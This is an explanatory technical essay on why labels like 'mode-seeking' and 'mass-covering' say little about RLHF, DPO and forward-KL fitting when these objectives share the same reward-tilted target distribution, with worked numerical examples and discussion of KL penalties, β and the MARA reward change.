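# What "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" predict about preference training when the objectives share an optimum

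## Background: preference training and the two directions of KL divergence

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then train the model to produce responses of the preferred kind more often. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

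Researchers often label preference-training methods "mode-seeking" or "mass-covering". The terms describe how one probability distribution approximates another, called the target. A mode-seeking fit concentrates on some regions where the target has high probability and neglects others. A mass-covering fit puts probability wherever the target does, even if it also puts some where the target has almost none. In a language model, the mode-seeking error would show up as repetitive answers and the mass-covering error as occasional bad ones.

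### How preference training works

A language model is a *policy*, π(y|x), that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Preference training usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on good example responses. This starting model is the *reference policy*, π_ref, and the training limits how far the new policy can move from it.

The data are preference pairs. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the reference policy produces two responses to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. To learn from these choices, researchers assume that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x,y), and that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model a labeller prefers y1 to y2 with probability

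σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters: adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference.

RLHF uses the pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, often the language model itself with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. They then use reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximizes

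(average reward of the policy's own responses) − β KL(π || π_ref).

The subtracted term is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the trained policy produces, and β sets its weight. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that the policy barely changes when β is large; when β is small, training can increase reward more freely and may over-optimize it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

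For any fixed reward, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

It is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This reward-tilted distribution is the *target*.

DPO reaches for the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term is log Z(x), since computing it means summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and Bradley–Terry needs nothing except that difference. Putting the policy in training in the place of π* gives a loss for each pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

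−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the *implicit reward*. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Training uses a fixed dataset and doesn't sample from the policy. This mattered in practice because, as Lambert recalls, many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023.

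There is also a plainer way to aim at π*, which is to treat it as a source of training data. Developers take responses from the reference policy, score them, and train on them by ordinary maximum likelihood, counting each response in proportion to exp(r(x,y)/β). With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a response count about 7.4 times as much. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Generative Policies*, set out this method for reinforcement learning from fixed records of past behaviour. They show that it minimizes a KL divergence between the target and the policy, and that reward maximization with a KL penalty minimizes the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. (Their β multiplies the reward where Rafailov and colleagues divide by it, so a large β in one paper corresponds to a small β in the other.)

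### What the direction changes

For two distributions p and q, the KL divergence is

KL(p || q) = the average, over samples x from p, of log(p(x)/q(x)).

Bishop proves in the *Information Theory* section of *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) that this quantity is never negative and equals zero only when p and q are the same distribution. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, because the average is then taken over samples from the other distribution.

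The *forward KL*, KL(π* || π), is the average of log(π*(y|x)/π(y|x)) over responses from the target π*. Training cannot change the log π* term, so minimizing the forward KL means maximizing the average log-probability of the target's responses under the policy π. Weighted likelihood training counts as *forward-KL fitting* because it does this using responses from π_ref, weighted to represent responses from π*. The *reverse KL*, KL(π || π*), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)) over the trained policy's own responses.

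The penalty in RLHF, KL(π || π_ref), measures how far the trained policy is from the reference policy, and it helps define the target. The reverse KL from the policy to that target measures how far the policy still is from it. The two are easy to confuse because the trained policy is in the same position in both, and many papers call the penalty the reverse KL.

Suppose the target gives some group of responses a total probability of 0.1, and the policy gives them none. The forward KL is then infinite, however well the policy matches the target on the other 90%, because it includes the log of a positive probability divided by zero. The reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so the missing group contributes nothing to it. If the policy otherwise copies the target and spreads the spare 0.1 proportionally over the rest, the reverse KL is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The forward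 KL is called mass-covering because minimizing it forces the policy to cover the target's mass, while the reverse KL is called mode-seeking because minimizing it leaves the policy free to drop some.

The reverse KL also has an infinite penalty, for putting probability where the target has none. In practice, language models give every response some probability, so the penalties are large but finite, and the asymmetry remains. For example, if the policy gives the neglected group a total probability of one in a million, that group adds about 1.15 to the forward KL and almost nothing to the reverse KL.

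### Fitting one bell curve to two peaks

The usual illustration is to approximate a target that has two separate peaks with a single Gaussian. The target is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), where N(m, v) is the normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean m and variance v.

The best fit under the forward KL follows from moment matching. The machine-learning blog post *KL-Divergence as an Objective Function*, from Graduate Descent, derives this rule for a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussians: the best fit has the same average statistics as the target. For a Gaussian, that means the same mean and variance. The target has mean 0 and variance 10, of which 1 comes from the width of each peak and 9 from the peaks' distance from the centre. The best fit is therefore N(0, 10), a wide, low curve with its maximum at x = 0, in the valley between the target's peaks. Its density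 there is about 28 times the target's.

The reverse KL is lowest when the fit is close to one of the peaks. Where N(3, 1) has nearly all its mass, for example, the target's density is about half as high, because half the target's mass is in the other peak. The log-ratio there is close to log 2, so the reverse KL is about 0.69. By symmetry, N(−3, 1) does equally well, and which one the optimizer finds depends on where it starts. In Graduate Descent's *Interactive KL Divergence Fitting*, readers can see that the reverse-KL fit may differ after each reset, while the forward-KL fit always converges to the same curve.

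| Fit | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1) | 8.31 | 0.69 |
| Equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) | 0 | 0 |

People tend to leave out the case in the bottom row, where the fit is a mixture of two Gaussians with adjustable means, variances and weights. This family includes the target itself. Both divergences are zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so both directions have the same best fit, and it has two peaks. They gave different answers earlier, N(0, 10) and N(3, 1), because no single Gaussian can match the target and each divergence ranks the imperfect options differently. When a perfect fit is available, the ranking of the other options doesn't affect which fit is best.

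Even when the fit is a single Gaussian, minimising the reverse KL does not always select one peak. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, fitted one Gaussian to a two-peaked mixture by reverse KL, and the result straddled both peaks. The standard example is fairly close to this outcome. If its peaks are moved in to −2 and 2, a broad Gaussian centred on 0 with a variance of about 4.2 has a reverse KL of about 0.23, against 0.63 for N(2, 1). The target density between the peaks is then high enough that covering the valley adds less to the reverse KL than leaving out half the target. So "mode-seeking" is a tendency of the reverse KL, and its strength depends on both the shape of the target and the family of distributions being fitted.

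### Where the labels come from

The contrast comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics. When a distribution is too complicated to compute with, variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family. That family almost never contains the true distribution, so the choice of divergence visibly affects the fit. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, called the forward direction "inclusive", a term he took from earlier work by Frey and colleagues, and the reverse direction "exclusive". He also described a "mode-seeking property" of divergences that force the fit to zero wherever the target is zero.

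One of Minka's examples has two binary variables, x and y. x equals 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, and y always equals x. The approximation has to treat x and y as independent. The inclusive fit gives the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) probabilities of 1/16 and 9/16, and puts the remaining 6/16 on mismatched pairs that never occur. The exclusive fit puts all the probability on (1,1) and misses (0,0). Minka considered neither fit better in itself, because the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to keep. He also noted that the exclusive fit goes to the peak with the most total mass, which need not be the tallest one, so "mode-seeking" is a slightly loose name for it.

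The reverse KL has a practical advantage in variational inference. Graduate Descent explains that one can minimize it without knowing the target's normalizing constant, the counterpart of Z(x), whereas minimizing the forward KL requires averages over the target.

In generative modelling, the forward KL is the more convenient direction. Researchers have only samples from the target distribution of real images or sentences, and maximizing the likelihood of those samples amounts to minimizing the forward KL. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, used the difference between the two directions to explain why text models of the time sometimes drifted into nonsense. Maximum likelihood pushes a model to cover everything in the data, even if the model then also produces things that are not in it. He thought the reverse KL was a better ideal for generating realistic samples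 but impractical, because a finite set of samples gives no usable target density between those samples.

Huszár noted that both directions are consistent, meaning that either one recovers the true distribution given enough data and a flexible enough model. They lead to different errors when the model cannot fit that distribution. Later writers who use the labels often omit this condition.

Researchers working on preference training adopted the terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering", but they disagree about which one describes DPO. Omura and colleagues class DPO as mode-seeking because the RLHF objective it is derived from contains the penalty KL(π || π_ref). Other papers group it with forward-KL methods and call it mass-covering. Both labels refer to the same loss, whose optimum under ideal conditions is π*, the distribution that RLHF and forward-KL fitting also return.

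## Working out which distribution the objective targets

Before judging a mode-seeking or mass-covering label, we need to write down the target distribution. A small example makes it easier to follow the proof that RLHF, forward-KL fitting and DPO share the target π*. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A to D. The reference policy produces A and C often, and B and D rarely. A and B are good responses with a reward of 1, while C and D have a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is about 7.39 for A and B, and 1 for C and D.

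| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref × exp(r/β) | Target π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 2.956 | 0.705 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.176 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.095 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Total | 1 | | 4.195 | 1 |

Dividing each term by the total, Z(x) = 4.195, gives the target distribution. The combined probability of the good responses rises from 50% to 88%. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, so A is still four times as likely as B, and C is still four times as likely as D.

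### RLHF minimizes the reverse KL to the target

The RLHF objective does not mention π*, but Rafailov and colleagues show in an appendix that it is there all the same. Write J(π) for the objective at a single prompt x. The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = average, over y from π, of [ r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

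The next step is to take out a factor of −β and write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β × average, over y from π, of log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ].

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the expression in the denominator adds up to Z(x) and not to 1, so it isn't a probability distribution. By the definition of the target, however, it equals Z(x) π*(y|x). Substituting that and moving log Z(x) out of the average gives

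J(π) = −β KL(π || π*) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and β, and policy training changes none of them, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the target. That divergence is zero at π* and positive for every other policy, so π* is the only maximizer. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this equation in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, treating reward maximization as matching one distribution to another.

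The equation holds for every policy, including bad ones, so it also gives the price of missing the target. Here are four policies for the example:

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Average reward | KL from the reference policy | Objective J | Reverse KL to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.434 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.916 | 0.542 | 0.350 |
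| Only good responses | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.127 |
| Target | 0.705, 0.176, 0.095, 0.024 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 | 0 |

In every row, J is 0.717 minus half of the number in the last column. The policy that always answers A gets the highest possible reward, but its J is barely higher than the untrained model's because the penalty cancels most of the gain. The objective ranks this collapsed policy far below one that reproduces the whole target, although readers who hear that RLHF is mode-seeking may expect it to favour this kind of collapse.

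### Forward-KL fitting has the same minimizer

The forward KL, KL(π* || π), is also zero at π* and positive everywhere else, so π* is its only minimizer. Weighted likelihood training reaches the same optimum in the example. Suppose 100 responses sampled from the reference policy match its probabilities exactly, with 40 of A, 10 of B, 40 of C and 10 of D. After weighting by exp(r/β), they count as 295.6, 73.9, 40 and 10 responses. A policy that can represent any distribution maximizes the weighted log-likelihood by giving each response a probability equal to its share of the total weight. These probabilities are 0.705, 0.176, 0.095 and 0.024, the same as under π*.

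Ji and colleagues argue that DPO minimizes the forward KL and therefore produces a "mean-seeking" policy, their term for mass-covering. They accept that forward and reverse KL have the same analytic solution, and their objection to DPO concerns models that cannot represent it.

### DPO recovers the target from preferences

DPO has no rewards to work with, only labellers' choices. Take two responses y1 and y2, and let p be the probability that a labeller prefers y1. Let d be the implicit reward of y1 minus that of y2. With unlimited data, a fraction p of the comparisons between them favour y1 and the rest favour y2, so the average DPO loss on this pair is

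L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The slope of L with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so L falls until σ(d) reaches p and then rises. Under Bradley–Terry, p equals σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)). Since σ is one-to-one, L is minimized where the implicit reward gap d equals the true reward gap r(x,y1) − r(x,y2).

The true gap between A and C is 1, and labellers prefer A about 73% of the time. The loss is 0.693 at a gap of 0, where training starts, and 0.582 at a gap of 1. At a gap of 3 it rises to 0.855, worse than at the start, because labellers choose C 27% of the time and each of those choices adds a large loss when the policy is overconfident in A.

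The target reproduces the true reward gap between A and C. Its implicit reward for A is 0.5 × log(0.705/0.4), or about 0.283, and for C it is 0.5 × log(0.095/0.4), or about −0.717, a difference of 1. Each is lower than the true reward (1 for A and 0 for C) by β log Z(x), which is 0.717 here. This shift is the same for every response, so it changes no preference, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

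It remains to show that no other policy fits the preferences equally well. Let u be the factor by which the trained policy multiplies the reference probability of C. D has the same reward as C, so its factor is also u. A and B have implicit rewards that are higher by 1, and with β = 0.5 this means a factor of 7.39u. The reference policy gives the two groups a probability of 0.5 each, and the new probabilities must add up to 1:

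0.5 × 7.39u + 0.5 × u = 1.

The only solution is u = 0.238, which gives C a probability of 0.095 and the other responses their target values. Similarly, in the general case, once all the reward gaps match, π(y|x) must be π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) times a constant, which can only be 1/Z(x).

How often each pair is drawn does not change the optimum, because π* minimizes the loss on every pair at once. If both responses come from the reference policy, 32% of the pairs are A with C and only 2% are B with D, but π* fits both pairs exactly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the gradient of the DPO loss that shows this. Each pair contributes the difference between the labellers' preference probability and the one the policy implies, and at π* all these differences are zero. Frequencies begin to matter when a policy cannot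 fit every pair and has to fit some less closely to fit others better.

Shi and colleagues state the shared optimum as their Proposition 1. They measure a policy's value by the RLHF objective under the true reward, averaged over prompts. If the family of reward models contains the true reward and the family of policies contains π*, then with unlimited data and exact optimization, the RLHF and DPO policies have the same value, which is the highest any policy in the family can reach. This holds because RLHF learns the true reward in its first stage and so maximizes the right objective in its second, while π* minimizes the DPO loss. The proposition compares values, but it implies that the policies are equal too, since a policy's value falls short of the maximum by β times its reverse KL to π*. Shi and colleagues add that the two methods take different paths to this solution and converge at different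 rates.

### What each condition does

The shared optimum depends on unlimited data, Bradley–Terry preferences, comparisons that link all the responses, an exact reward model, the same β and reference policy across objectives, a policy class that contains π*, and global optimization.

Under Bradley–Terry, each preference probability corresponds to a reward gap. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. No policy can match these preferences, because its implicit reward would have to drop by 1 at every step around the loop and still end where it began. The best compromise depends on how often each pair appears. If all three are equally common, every gap is zero. If most comparisons are between A and B, that gap is close to 1 and the other two have the wrong sign. An unrestricted reward model trained on the same pairs would reach the same compromise, so RLHF and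 DPO would still agree. But no true reward fits these preferences, so their shared target can change from one dataset to the next.

The comparisons must link all the responses, either directly or through a chain. In the example, comparing A with B, A with C, and C with D is enough. If labellers compare only A with B and C with D, the data determine the proportions within each pair but not how much probability each pair should get. The policies (0.792, 0.198, 0.008, 0.002) and (0.008, 0.002, 0.792, 0.198) then have the same DPO loss, although one almost always gives a good response and the other almost never does. A reward model trained on these pairs has the same problem, because adding a constant to both scores in one pair doesn't change its loss. If the reference policy generates both responses in each comparison and gives every response some probability, unlimited data will eventually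 link them all, but real datasets leave out nearly all possible responses.

RLHF and forward-KL fitting build their target from a reward model's scores, and only the differences between those scores have to be exact. Shi and colleagues construct a case where no available reward model can get them right. Two responses are equally good and a third is worse, but every available model has to score the worse one at the average of the other two. The best fit to the preferences gives all three the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy unchanged. DPO has no separate reward model, and with an unrestricted policy it recovers π* from the same preferences.

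The target depends on β and the reference policy, so two methods that use different ones have different targets. Doubling β to 1 in the example changes the target to (0.585, 0.146, 0.215, 0.054). A reward model that gave a gap of 0.5 where the true gap is 1 would have the same effect, since only the ratio r/β enters the formula. If a DPO model and an RLHF model differ in how concentrated they are, the cause may be different targets, which is worth checking before attributing the difference to the loss. Ji and colleagues split β into two factors, one that scales the KL penalty and one that blends the trained policy with the reference policy before the objective is computed. They show that with an unrestricted policy, every split with the same product has the same optimum. Ordinary RLHF is one split, and another corresponds to the way DPO uses β.

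The target depends on the reference policy in the loss, which need not be the model that wrote the responses. In the example, with β back at 0.5, replacing the reference policy with a uniform distribution gives a target of (0.440, 0.440, 0.060, 0.060), even if the labelled pairs stay the same. This matters in practice for public preference datasets, where the model that produced the responses may be unavailable. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference policy by maximum likelihood on the preferred responses. The substitute is meant to reduce the mismatch with the original model, but it also becomes the distribution that the reward tilts.

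The policy class must contain π*, which was not true of the single Gaussian fitted to two peaks. Rafailov and colleagues meet this condition in their derivation by allowing the policy to be any distribution. Finally, training must reach the global optimum. The DPO loss is convex in the implicit reward gaps, so it has no false minima as a function of those gaps, but it is not convex in the weights of a neural network. Kong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that the unavoidable constraints of real training can obscure the equivalence with RLHF.

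### A target can favour the response that people like less

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that a further condition is necessary, one that concerns the quality of the reference policy. They start from a consequence of the formula for π*. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

log(π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

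The reward term is positive, but the reference term can be negative and larger in magnitude, in which case π* gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yang and colleagues state in their International Conference on Machine Learning poster that DPO equals RLHF if and only if π* favours the preferred response in every pair.

The running example contains such a pair when β is 1. B has the higher reward, but the reference policy produces C four times as often. The reference term is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.386, and the reward term is 1, so their sum is −0.386. The target therefore gives C a probability of 0.215 and B a probability of 0.146.

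DPO has the same optimum here. The implicit reward at the target is log(0.146/0.1), or 0.380, for B and log(0.215/0.4), or −0.620, for C. The gap is 1, as Bradley–Terry requires when labellers pick B over C 73% of the time. The optimal policy can still produce C more often than B, because Bradley–Terry relates choices to rewards and does not constrain how often a policy produces each response. DPO fits the change from the reference policy, and the optimal change raises B's probability and lowers C's without reversing their order.

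Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their proof includes only comparisons in which the labeller chose the preferred response. They take π*, shift a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and show that the DPO loss falls. For B and C, widening the implicit reward gap from 1 to 1.2 does lower the loss on comparisons in which the labeller chose B, from 0.313 to 0.263. But when the 27% of choices that go to C are included, the average loss on the pair rises from 0.582 to 0.586.

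The calculation also doesn't use the condition on the reference policy. If it were sound, it would show that π* fails to minimize the DPO loss for good reference policies too, which contradicts the other half of the same theorem. It does describe what happens on a dataset in which every pair has one label, where the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. That problem comes from finite data and arises whether the reference policy is good or bad.

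Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues come close to conceding the point. They say that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response π* favours, and they give the same formula for the optimal log-ratio under DPO and RLHF. They also acknowledge that RLHF itself converges to a policy that favours the rejected response when the reference policy is bad enough. So the paper identifies an easily overlooked property of the target rather than refuting the shared optimum. A KL-regularized objective makes preferred responses more likely than they were, but not necessarily more likely than the rejected ones.

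The target may often favour the rejected response. Yang and colleagues estimated that it does so in 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, as the reference policy and β = 0.1. The reward term averaged 0.20, while the reference term had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the reference policy determined which response the target favoured in nearly every pair.

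The exact figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, each additional word lowers a response's probability, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, whatever their quality. In many of these pairs, the preferred response may simply be longer. Second, the reward scores look too small for the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 0.1, an average reward term of 0.20 means an average reward gap of 0.02, at which labellers would choose the better response 50.5% of the time. If labellers agreed 95% of the time, the gap would be about 3 and the reward term about 30, enough to reverse many of the reference policy's rankings.

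Yang and colleagues also made the reference policy worse on purpose by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained from it with DPO and with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of another model, DPO won 15% to 17% of comparisons and CPO won 24% to 28%, after a correction for length. A bad reference policy evidently hurts DPO, but it should also hurt RLHF if the two share a target. The experiment cannot show that they differ because it has no RLHF model trained from the same reference policies.

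CPO avoids the problem by adding a term to the objective that rewards giving the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which deliberately moves the optimum away from π*. A developer who wants to keep the original objective can lower β instead. In the example, B becomes more probable than C once β falls below about 0.72, in both RLHF and DPO. Yang and colleagues recommend adjusting β to fix the problem in RLHF, and this also works for DPO because the formula for the optimum is the same.

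## Checking whether the target is already concentrated

Language models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. That alone does not show that the training was mode-seeking, because the target may be just as narrow. If π* puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a policy that nearly always gives that answer is close to the optimum, and minimizing either the forward or the reverse KL would lead to the same policy. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that common training settings produce such narrow targets.

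Checking the target requires no training. Dividing π*(y1|x) by π*(y2|x) cancels Z(x), and taking logarithms gives the equation that Yang and colleagues applied to preferred and rejected responses:

log[π*(y1|x)/π*(y2|x)] = log[π_ref(y1|x)/π_ref(y2|x)] + (r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))/β.

For two good responses, it shows whether the target keeps both.

### Equal rewards preserve the reference policy's odds

When two responses have the same reward, the last term is zero and β drops out. In the running example, A therefore stays four times as likely as B at every β. Lowering β only moves probability from the bad responses to the good ones. As β approaches zero, the target approaches (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0).

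GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this situation is standard in training on mathematics, where a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every incorrect one a reward of 0. If a model starts out using one correct method a thousand times as often as another, the optimal policy keeps that ratio. In a simulation with two equally rewarded groups of answers, the trained policy never favoured the group that the reference policy produced less often.

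Overall variety still falls, because the bad responses disappear. One measure of variety is the exponential of the entropy, the number of equally likely responses that would have the same entropy. It is 3.3 for the reference policy in the example, 2.4 for the target at β = 0.5, and 1.6 as β approaches zero. A researcher who measured only this number would see diversity halve, even though the balance between A and B had not changed.

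Equal rewards do not by themselves make a target narrow. They preserve the reference policy's relative probabilities among the good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. This standard is stricter than having more than one peak, and it partly explains why their title is so sweeping.

### Small reward gaps can produce enormous odds

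The reward term is divided by β, and the odds depend on its exponential. Suppose A and B differ in reward by only 0.1. The odds of A to B in the target are then:

| β | Equal rewards | A's reward higher by 0.1 | B's reward higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 to 1 | 10.9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 to 1 | 88,000 to 1 | 1 to 5,500 |

Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 0.1 means that labellers choose the better response only 52.5% of the time, yet at β = 0.01 the optimal policy almost never produces the worse one. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the same gap multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse by about 2.7 × 10^43. An error of 0.1 in a learned reward model's score has the same effect as a real difference of that size.

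In the last column, the answer that is more likely under the target changes as β falls. A and B are equally likely only when β equals 0.1/log 4, or about 0.072. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 each under the reference policy. Another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95 each. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132, and the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The policy could assign any probability to each output, so a limited policy class cannot explain this behaviour, as it could when a single Gaussian had to fit two peaks.

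Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar result for strategies, which they define as groups of responses that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. With a KL penalty, the optimum concentrates on the best strategy when its reward lead is large enough relative to β. For example, a strategy that starts with 10% of the probability and has a reward 0.1 higher than every other strategy gets over 99% of the target probability once β is below about 0.015.

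*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. The proof shows only that the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference policy does. An optimum that favors one answer over another by 88,000 to 1 also meets this condition, and someone who sampled a few hundred answers from it would almost certainly never see the rarer one.

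### A forward-KL penalty has a different target

A common proposal for preserving variety is to reverse the penalty, replacing KL(π || π_ref) with KL(π_ref || π). This changes the objective and therefore the target, whereas forward-KL fitting keeps π* as the target and minimizes KL(π* || π). Supporters of the proposal often cite the mass-covering label, which confuses a forward-KL regularizer with forward-KL fitting.

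To find the new target, consider adding a little probability to a response y. Per unit of probability, the objective gains r(y) in reward and βπ_ref(y)/π(y) from the smaller penalty. At the optimum this total must be the same number, λ, for every response, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

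where λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues derive this optimum, as do Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*.

In the running example with β = 0.5, λ is about 1.309 and the forward-KL penalty's target is (0.647, 0.162, 0.153, 0.038). The usual penalty's target, π*, is (0.705, 0.176, 0.095, 0.024). A is four times as likely as B in both, but the forward-KL penalty leaves more probability on the bad responses, C and D, which together have 19% of its target and 12% of π*. Both shares shrink as β falls, but the share in π* shrinks much faster. At β = 0.1, C and D have 4.8% of the forward-KL target and less than 0.01% of π*. Extra entropy in a model trained with the forward-KL penalty may therefore come from bad responses.

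When the good responses have unequal rewards, β determines which penalty gives more lopsided odds. If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.9, a forward-KL penalty gives odds of about 12.8 to 1 at β = 0.1, slightly more lopsided than the 10.9 to 1 under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, it gives about 103 to 1, far less lopsided than the usual penalty's 88,000 to 1. When β is small, the forward-KL odds grow roughly in proportion to 1/β, while the odds under π* grow exponentially in 1/β. A forward-KL penalty can therefore preserve variety, but only because it defines a less concentrated target.

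GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards in general, training with this penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Training still averages the reward over the policy's own responses, whereas a forward KL averages over the target's.

Other divergences have the same limitation when rewards are equal. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links the loss of diversity to the mode-seeking reverse KL and proposes using other f-divergences instead. According to Zhang and Ba, the optimal policy under a penalty from this family gives each response a probability equal to its reference probability times a function of its reward. Two responses with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so no penalty from this family can make B more common relative to A at the optimum.

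It can even be unclear which penalty a training run used. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models, estimates the reverse KL from the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the policy samples. Zhang and Ba show that the usual estimator is correct on average but that differentiating it gives the gradient of the forward KL at each token. A run labelled "reverse-KL regularized" may in effect have used a forward-KL penalty.

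Zhang and Ba nevertheless attribute their results to forward KL being more mode-covering. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven datasets. It averaged 42.3% with their forward-KL penalty and 36.4% with the reverse-KL version, and its entropy stayed higher with forward KL for most of training. But the two penalties define different optima, and an extra term that acts like an entropy bonus raised the reverse-KL score to 42.5%. The reference policy was also a running average of the trained policy, so neither formula for a fixed reference describes the final model exactly.

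Their appendix allows a better comparison by giving a transformation of the reward that makes the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty equal to the one under a forward-KL penalty. In the running example, it shrinks the reward gap between good and bad responses from 1 to about 0.72. If a forward-KL run still produced more varied answers than a reverse-KL run after that correction, with the same fixed reference policy, a difference in targets could not be the reason.

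### Changing the reward to keep rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target directly. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the rewards of good responses that the reference policy rarely produces. A developer sets a threshold for a good response and chooses as the anchor, z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

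r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)),

while the other rewards stay the same. In the example, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × log 4, or about 1.69. The bonus exactly cancels B's disadvantage under the reference policy, and the target becomes (0.461, 0.461, 0.062, 0.016). In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of sampled responses, so it cannot help a good answer that the policy never samples.

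The algebra assumes the usual reverse-KL penalty. With a forward-KL penalty, the same bonus overshoots in the example, giving B about 0.60 and A about 0.26. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that MARA in effect weakens the KL regularization for high-reward samples, which is risky if the reward model scores strange text highly.

The first test of MARA used a task with a known ideal output. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, was asked to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Any correctly formatted choice earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Ordinary training was repeated with several values of β and several random seeds, and all but one of the runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which it had produced more often before training. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

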